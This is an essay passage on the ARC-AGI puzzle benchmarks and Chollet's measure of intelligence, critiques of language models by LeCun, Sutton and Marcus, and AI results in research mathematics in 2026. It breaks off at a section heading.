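Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wrote that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge lets a developer "buy" any level of skill at a task. A program that plays a game brilliantly after millions of practice games may be very bad at learning. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, the core of his formula is

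$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant data it received while learning. If two systems reach the same score, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. Chollet defined these quantities by the length of the shortest computer programs that would perform the task. Nobody can calculate such lengths in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for grading systems.

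The test he designed was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. This is a very easy puzzle in the same style, with each digit standing for a colour and 0 for an empty square:

```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
0 3 0    0 0 0       5 0 0    0 0 0       0 0 6    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0       0 0 8 -> 0 0 0       4 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 2    0 3 2       0 0 0    5 0 8       0 0 0    ? ? ?
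```

The coloured squares fall to the bottom, so the last row of the answer is 4 0 6. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and usually two to six demonstrations. The next puzzle might involve completing a symmetrical pattern or deleting everything except the largest shape. A solver needs a small child's knowledge of objects, counting and symmetry, but it can't look up the rule because each puzzle has a new one.

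In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet explained why language models should fail at ARC puzzles. He thinks of a language model as a store of small programs picked up from text. In his view, the model solves a school mathematics problem by fetching a matching program and filling in the numbers, but no stored program matches an ARC puzzle, so the solver has to build a new one out of pieces, which he calls program synthesis.

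Patel suggested that the models might have trouble reading pictures turned into rows of digits. Chollet answered that a model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles can solve small variations of them, so it can evidently read the grids. Patel also asked why adapting to new things matters if a model has already seen nearly everything. Chollet replied that no training set can cover a world that keeps changing.

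### The first version and o3

For five years the results supported him. GPT-3 scored 0 in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's major attempt to improve its models through pretraining, got only about 10%, according to The Decoder. Average people recruited online scored about 85%. The first version of the test was partly open to brute force, since a program that blindly tried combinations of simple operations could solve up to half the puzzles.

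When Patel asked whether the biggest language model would reach 80% within a year, Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical". He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases where they adapted to truly new tasks on the fly. In the same interview he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quoted the remark again in October 2026. Chollet complained that OpenAI had led laboratories to stop publishing their frontier research, and that excitement about language models had starved other approaches.

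Six months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed 80%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written by Chollet for the organisation that runs the tests, gives results on 100 private puzzles at two settings:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra 12 points came from running more attempts rather than longer ones. The first six attempts were enough to achieve most of the score, at roughly five times the $5 it cost to pay a person.

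A bigger pretraining run can't be the main explanation for o3's gain, given GPT-4.5's result. Practice is harder to rule out, because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. But o3 trained on only about 300 of these puzzles, and the private ones had different rules. The best small-model entry in mid-2024 needed millions of generated puzzles and fine-tuning on each test puzzle as it came up to score 35%. Unless OpenAI used much more ARC-like data than it disclosed, most of o3's gain came from reasoning at length, which it had learned through reinforcement learning.

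Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that nobody could have achieved it by giving GPT-4 more computing power. He concluded that "simply scaling up" the methods of 2019 to 2023 was not enough and that further progress would need new ideas. He suggested, while acknowledging that he was speculating, that o3 searched through possible chains of thought with a second model judging them.

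Chollet was right that something had to be added to pretraining. But Patel had told him in June that supporters of scale expected to add some form of reinforcement learning or longer thinking to a large model, and thought it would be fairly straightforward. Chollet had replied that this was not a detail but "everything." OpenAI announced o1 three months after that and o3 three months after o1. It is hard to see how the company had delayed progress by five years or more when it was about to supply the missing part and build it on a language model. His complaint about secrecy was better founded, since he had to guess how o3 worked.

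### The second version: a harder test in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes an effort to remove puzzles that almost trivial methods could solve. Chollet had said in December that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. In May, the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, which was different from the one that had done so well, scored 3%.

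Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November. In the foundation's annual contest, where entries must run offline, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, attributes much of the early progress to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and revises it. ARC puzzles suit this method unusually well because the demonstrations include the correct output grids. Before submitting an answer, a system can test a proposed rule on the demonstrations and reject it if it produces a wrong grid.

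The same report warns of a new form of contamination. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the digits by the colours they stand for in ARC, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. Gemini 3 had apparently seen a lot of ARC material in training. That teaches it what sort of rule to expect, though it doesn't give it the answers to private puzzles.

*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the company Cognizant, gives some idea of how much a model can achieve by training on ARC data alone. The model has 75 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's size, and training and testing took about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the first version's public test puzzles but only 17% of the second version's. The cheaper o3 setting had solved about the same share of the first version's private puzzles.

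By Chollet's argument, then, the first version was a weaker test than he intended, because a developer could get a good score by training a model on similar puzzles. This was harder to do with the second version. The large rise in scores on that version also came mostly from reasoning models, but no company published the comparison that would show how much of it was due to better reasoning and how much to familiarity with the format.

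Costs also fell quickly, by a factor of 390 per task in one year according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 approaches. A drop of that size would reduce o3's $4,560 per puzzle to about $12. A method that had looked like an expensive demonstration was becoming practical, as Chollet had predicted.

### The third version: games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static grids with small games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work them out by trying actions and noticing what changes, then win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games. The best of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%.

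The scoring rule made low scores look even lower. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets at 115%. Ten times as many actions as a person therefore earns 1%, not 10%. The person in question is the second-best of ten first-time players. One critic, quoted in eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, argued that the foundation had designed the method to produce low scores.

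The penalty can't explain scores below 1%, though. The foundation planned to stop a model once it had used five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level as slowly as the rules allowed would have scored $(1/5)^2$, or 4%, overall. The models of March 2026 were leaving most levels unfinished. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, describes failures in which the models saw what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it, or mistook the game for one they knew from training.

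Scores then rose sharply. The middle column below shows scores in the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The right-hand column shows scores in setups that also preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
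| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(In the results the foundation released on December 4, Faisal gives Fable 5.2 a slightly higher score, 81.2%.)

Some of this comes from software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI got the 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol by changing two settings. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. These changes raised the score almost fivefold without altering the model. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the benchmark, but he still ruled out software built around the test. Researchers at Duke University had shown the problem with such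 software in the spring, when Opus 4.6 used handmade software to score 97.1% on a game the researchers knew but scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The right-hand column is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since a person doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. But scores from one column can't be compared with scores from the other. Early coverage set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. So the new model scored far higher even with the same setup.

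ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, raising effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored over 98% at both levels. This suggests that Astra could already work out the games, and that it lost most of its points in the standard setup because it had to work them out again.

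### Better reasoning or better practice?

Claude Opus 5's big jump on ARC-AGI-3 was the first by a model whose developers could have seen the new format before finishing their work. Anthropic didn't explain the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares it with results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games.

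Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize team replied that one bad game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less. Most likely, the model reasoned better in general, and practice on similar games added to its lead on the public benchmark. Astra came out later still, so the same doubt applies to it, though a score close to 100% on private games is hard to reach with a few familiar tricks.

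People outside OpenAI also can't tell how much of Astra's gain came from pretraining. The first version of ARC showed that predicting more text was not enough at any size developers had tried, but not that pretraining was unimportant. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, just before these results.

Astra's play in the games looks a lot like what Chollet had said was missing. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of the state and plan moves. That is close to building a new program on the fly. Chollet had expected the best route to be deep learning guiding a search through executable programs, but Astra worked out its rules in its own notes and reasoning. So ARC counts against both the view that predicting text is sufficient and the view that language models were a detour.

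A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean human-level intelligence under Chollet's definition, even though GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The benchmark counts the experience a player gains inside the game. Chollet's formula also divides by the relevant knowledge and experience the player already had, which for a language model includes any puzzles and games in its training data. A person starts with far less of that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

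### Moving the goalposts

Every time models mastered a version of the test, the foundation had a harder one ready and said that passing the old one hadn't meant general AI. People impressed by the scores see this as moving the goalposts.

Chollet replies that the goal was never a score on one test. In December 2024, before the second version was public, he wrote that general AI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. On that view, trying to make new versions is how to test for general AI. He has also conceded progress when the results went against him. He called o3 a breakthrough on the day its score came out. In spring 2026, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he said that any rapid improvement on the third version would be real progress towards AGI. In September,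 his foundation described Astra as a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization".

The foundation's publicity is harder to defend. According to Semafor, the foundation said the third version of the test would serve as a warning when true AGI arrived. Six months later a model had nearly reached the maximum score, and the foundation was "not claiming that it is AGI". In its defence, it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof. But a test that a system can pass without being general AI can only show that general AI hasn't arrived yet, so it can't serve as a warning that it has.

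Chollet's criterion does allow one measurement, how long each new version stays hard for models. The first, from 2019, stayed hard for about five years. Models passed 90% on the second within about 16 months, and on the third, with their reasoning preserved, in less than six months. If making such tests is becoming harder, general AI by his standard is getting closer, whatever the foundation says about any single score.

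The fourth version, planned for early 2027, may break with that standard. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", tasks that require new ideas. The first three versions were persuasive because almost anyone could solve puzzles that the machines couldn't. Most people rarely invent anything, so a low score on the new version will show that a model lacks a common human ability only if ordinary people can do the tasks.

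## Proposals to replace language models: world models and learning from experience

Some researchers still argue that language models are the wrong starting point, even after Astra's results on the ARC puzzles. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of computing's Turing Award, have each started a company to build alternatives, and so has Sutton's former student David Silver. LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works mostly by watching it, while Sutton and Silver want them to learn by acting and seeing what happens.

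### Predicting a summary of the scene

LeCun's alternative centres on a world model, which he describes in AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". This is difficult because most details of the future are unpredictable. If a plate falls off a table, anyone can predict that it will break on the floor, but not where each shard will land. A model that has to predict every pixel in a video of the fall wastes most of its computation on the positions of the shards.

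LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the scene instead. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers called representations. Another, the predictor, sees the representation of part of a video and estimates the representation of the rest. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video by minimising

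$$\|P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y)\|_1$$

Here $x$ is a video with patches removed, $y$ is the complete video, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The encoder can leave out whatever the predictor cannot predict, such as the paths of the shards.

The easiest way for the encoder to bring the difference to zero, however, is to give every video the same numbers. The slow copy helps to prevent this. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, found a subtler version of the problem with robot videos from many different rooms. Their model kept the background, which is easy to predict, and dropped the moving arm. It was useless for planning until they also trained it to work out, from two successive representations, what the robot had done in between. A model trained only to predict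 can therefore drop information that it needs for planning.

### What the robots could do

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings, without rewards or task labels. They gave the robot a photograph of the goal. The model predicted the results of 800 possible movements, kept those whose predicted representations were closest to the goal's, and repeated the process with similar movements. After ten rounds, the robot made the best movement, took another picture and started again.

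The researchers tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy recorded robot movements. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
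| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though grasping is part of the pick-and-place task. This could be due to chance, since there were so few trials, or to the extra help the robot received in the pick-and-place tasks, where it was given three photographs showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

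The same experiment gave some support to LeCun's view that predicting every detail is wasteful. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. At those speeds, a pick-and-place task of 18 movements would take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never completed the task. But nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, so a team that specialised in it might have done better.

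Meta continued this work after LeCun left in November 2025. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a photograph of the desired result, the largest grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. For context, they also ran $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot model that takes instructions in words. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials, but only 5% of grasping trials and none of the lifting trials, perhaps because its training data rarely used words like "lift". The two models differed in their training and in the kind of instructions they received, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

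RoboJEPA's prediction error fell along a smooth curve as computing power grew:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

$E$ is the floor, and the other letters are fitted constants. Abilities also appeared in order. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about $10^{22}$ operations, roughly a thirtieth of what GPT-3's training used. LeCun's design therefore still needs scale. A supporter could reasonably say that it is too early to judge the design, because it has been scaled up far less than language models.

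Data could be the harder limit. LeCun argues that the senses supply far more information than text does, but a robot also needs data showing which action led to which result. Zholus and colleagues gathered 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 23 public datasets, less than half the time a four-year-old has spent awake. They think their models have already learned nearly all they can from that data.

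### Planning over longer stretches

*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small JEPA that learns directly from pixels, and acknowledges that its planning "remains restricted to short horizons". LeCun proposes addressing this by planning at several levels. For example, someone in a New York office who wants to be in Paris plans to get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires going down to the street, without ever planning the whole trip as muscle movements.

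H-JEPA, which LeCun co-wrote, is an attempt to build this. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes its predictions down as goals. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the upper levels retained information about the robot's position but not about its legs. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning.

Most of that gain seems to come from the intermediate goals. When the researchers kept a single level of planning and used the more abstract representations only to measure distance to the goal, the three-level model scored at most 22%. A version with intermediate goals but one shared kind of representation got a little over half of the full system's score, so abstraction also helped when combined with intermediate goals. This clearly supports LeCun's idea, though only in a maze. On real robot videos,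 the researchers compared H-JEPA's plans with recorded human ones and saw an improvement, but they hadn't yet used it to control a physical robot.

H-JEPA carries the name of LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. The company launched with $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* observed that it then had no product or research result of its own. In September 2026, co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still doing research and had no products or dates to announce, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

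LeCun's opinion of language models has not changed much. He accepts that they have become very good at writing code, but he told WIRED that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known technical argument against language models fits on one slide. Suppose every token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

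$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about four times in 100,000. LeCun concluded in 2024 that this accumulation of errors is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

janus used the same formula against nostalgebraist to show that a small fall in $e$ makes long tasks possible. LeCun's point is that a long enough task defeats any fixed $e$. Both are correct as mathematics. What matters is whether the formula describes a language model, and it needs two assumptions that are doubtful.

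The argument assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. In practice, most tokens are easy to predict once the content of the answer is settled. If errors can occur only at the one token in 50 that involves a real choice, a 1,000-token answer has 20 chances for error. With a 1% chance of error at each, the whole answer is correct 82% of the time.

The more important assumption is that mistakes can't be corrected. A model might write 1,000 tokens in ten blocks of 100, with a program that can tell whether each block is right. If each try has a 37% chance of being right, the model needs an average of 2.7 tries per block. With up to ten tries per block, it completes all ten blocks about 90% of the time, and with up to 20 tries, 99.9% of the time, even though its error rate per token hasn't changed.

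A model that checks its own work gets a weaker version of this benefit. If it catches and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and it gets all 1,000 tokens right 90% of the time. At 10,000 tokens, the success rate is back to 37%. Imperfect checking makes the feasible task a hundred times longer, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with length.

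Results from reasoning models suggest that models often recover from errors. OpenAI's o3 solved about three quarters of the ARC puzzles with six attempts at each, and each attempt was about 56,000 tokens long. If every error were fatal, o3 could have made at most about one error per 36,000 tokens. Reasoning models abandon wrong approaches far more often than that, so most of their errors can't be fatal. The same slides also said language models were not good for mathematics, planning or using tools such as calculators, a list that is now badly out of date.

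LeCun could reply that training with reward was the major redesign he had asked for. That is partly fair, since his slides came out six months before o1, but o1 still writes one token after another, the feature he blamed. His argument is still strong where nobody can detect or undo a mistake. A model that starts from a false assumption will often check its work against that same assumption, and a robot that has dropped a glass can't undo the fall.

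World models also accumulate errors. Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, list this as a limitation of V-JEPA 2, because it too feeds its predictions back in as input. To correct for this, the robot looks again after every movement, much as a programming agent runs its code and reads the error message. Zholus and colleagues also trained RoboJEPA on its own predictions, so that it learned to cope with its mistakes. Lengthening these practice runs from two steps to ten markedly improved long-range prediction, and larger models began to do reliably better at reaching around an obstacle. In both kinds of system, feedback and practice keep errors under control, but predicting representations instead of tokens is not enough on its own.

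### The bitter lesson

Sutton objects to where language models get their knowledge. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on researchers' own understanding. The lesson is bitter because it makes those researchers' careful work obsolete. One of his examples was computer chess, where programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs that relied on human knowledge of strategy.

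Supporters of scaling treat GPT-3 and its successors as proof of Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton disagrees. 钟 (2026) explains in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* that Sutton thinks language models depend on a fixed stock of human data, can't evaluate their own output and stop learning once in use. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he puts them at about a quarter of intelligence.

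Whether language models follow the bitter lesson depends on what counts as building in human knowledge. If only hand-written rules count, GPT-3 is a good example of the lesson, because nobody wrote rules of grammar into it and its training method would work on almost any sequence. But its training text consists of things people already knew. If learning from that text also counts, Sutton would expect a system that finds things out for itself to overtake language models. Something similar had already happened in Go.

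### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games. AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days and about 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, a search program uses the network to look ahead along the most promising lines, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network's guess towards the move the search found, and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

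DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, which is the strongest evidence for Sutton's position.

Go suits this method unusually well, though. The rules specify exactly what each move does, so the search can look ahead without prediction errors, and the program doesn't have to learn the world model that LeCun's team is struggling to build. The rules also determine who won. A game takes a computer little time and losing does no harm, so a program can play millions of them.

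Self-play also solves the problem of getting started. Even when two players move at random, one of them wins, so the program can learn from its first game. Its opponent improves along with it, which keeps the games evenly matched. Most work doesn't provide this early feedback. An untrained language model that picks from GPT-2's vocabulary at random would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. Two of Qu's small models got stuck for the same reason. Language models get past this point by pretraining on human text, so anyone who wants to do without human data needs another way to start.

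### The era of experience

In an April 2025 paper on what they called the "era of experience", Silver and Sutton proposed agents that keep learning from their surroundings for months or years and use world models to predict the results of their actions. They expected experience to become the main source of improvement and eventually to dwarf the human data used to train today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*.

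Sutton's design is called OaK, for options and knowledge. An option is an action that takes some time, such as walking to the kitchen. The agent learns what each option leads to and plans with options instead of single movements, which is similar to what the upper levels of H-JEPA do. Sutton and LeCun disagree more about reward. In his 2024 slides, LeCun recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of planning, except when a plan turns out wrong, while Sutton has spent his career on reinforcement learning.

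Sutton also holds what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world will always be partly wrong, so the agent has to keep correcting it. He concludes that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake". The hypothesis is plausible, but it weakens Go as a precedent, because AlphaGo Zero learned everything it knew in a simulator that reproduced the whole game exactly.

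Learning from experience does not guarantee quick learning either. Transformer notes that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, while the publication's reporter passed her driving test after little more than 50 hours of supervised practice. An agent that learned this slowly would be of little use in a job where every mistake is expensive.

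The companies founded on these ideas have raised a lot of money but shown very little. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) noted in April that the company had no established product. In September it hired six senior people as "cofounders", including three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the appointments but declined to say more.

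Sutton founded Oak Lab in July with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, as The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports. Twenty watts is about what a human brain uses, and less than a thirtieth of what one Nvidia H100 chip can draw. This is a goal for the distant future and isn't evidence that the method works.

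### Neural networks with explicit rules

Gary Marcus has long recommended a third design, neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to symbolic programs that apply explicit rules to variables. Supporters cite language models that work with proof checkers, because a checker is a symbolic program and does the kind of reasoning Marcus said networks lacked. These systems support the claim that the combination is more reliable than a network alone. They are weaker evidence that networks can't reason without symbolic help, since the network finds the proof and the checker only accepts or rejects it. R1-Zero was trained with a checker but tested without one, and it still solved most of the AIME problems. If Marcus is right, models will remain unreliable wherever no symbolic program can help them, so the best test of his position is on tasks with no checker.

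### What language models have already absorbed

Training with reward has given language models a large part of what Sutton and Silver asked for. R1-Zero made about as many attempts at its problems as AlphaGo Zero played games, and both learned only from results. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. By then language models were solving open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He could reply that a proof checker or an answer key did the evaluating, but that objection would also count against AlphaGo Zero, his own best example, because the rules of Go determined who won its games.

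Continual learning is the part of these proposals that has not been built into language models. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it keeps what it learns on a job only in its notes. Notes can help a great deal. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored nearly perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games once the software preserved its reasoning. Sutton's view implies that notes will not be enough for a job that lasts a year, and that an agent that keeps changing its weights will overtake one that only takes notes. Nobody has yet shown an agent of the first kind doing professional work, so the two cannot be compared.

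His other prediction, that experience will replace human data as the main source of progress, had mixed support in 2026. Training with rewards produced much of the progress after GPT-4, but OpenAI then made large gains by improving its pretraining. He and Silver gave no date, so the prediction could still come true.

Researchers are also starting to combine LeCun's approach with language models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and got leading results among models of its size on questions about videos. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds JEPA-style prediction to a robot model that follows instructions in words. After a failed grasp, its robot opened the gripper and tried again, while robots running two models without that training did not. Its designers credit the human videos it learned from, in which people often grasp at something twice. But it did no better than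 $\pi_{0.5}$ at picking up a banana, and both succeeded about half the time.

LeCun's clearest prediction is that a machine that has learned how the world works from video will pick up a new physical skill with very little practice, and that a language model will not. V-JEPA 2 is a promising start, since it learned to move a cup with 62 hours of robot data. But clearing a dinner table is much harder, and language-based robot models can move cups too.

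## Research mathematics in 2026, and whether it shows general intelligence

Sutton's argument that generative AI can't make real discoveries is a recent form of an old objection. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Applied to language models, the objection is that a system trained on human text can only recombine it. The linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the best-known version in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of their training text according to how likely the pieces are to occur together. Marcus told the Royal Society in October 2025 that the models were "deeply flawed imitators", as R&D World reported. In *I Had A Dream*, from January 2026, the computer scientist Scott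 Aaronson wrote about a dream in which a fellow professor raised the bluntest form of the objection. She described a supposed AI that only looked up its answers in a table written by humans.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. This literature search was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

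Three results from 2026 are a better test, because nobody had solved the problems before.

### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give $n-1$ pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

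You can do better by choosing a longer distance as the unit. The number 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, so a point well inside a grid of whole numbers has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$. Shrink the grid until that distance is 1, and there are about $8n$ pairs. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways. Erdős used them to reach

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could prevent this.

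On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. With an exponent that small, Erdős's formula with $C = 1$ would still give more pairs until $n$ had over $10^{30}$ digits. The conjecture is false nonetheless, because it concerns what happens as $n$ grows without limit.

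The model replaced the square grid with arrangements that come from more complicated number systems. It used tools from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew those tools well but were surprised that they applied to distances between points in a plane.

People did little of the mathematics in the original proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper has no human authors. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem, but said little else about the training.

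Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes".

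### The cheapest network

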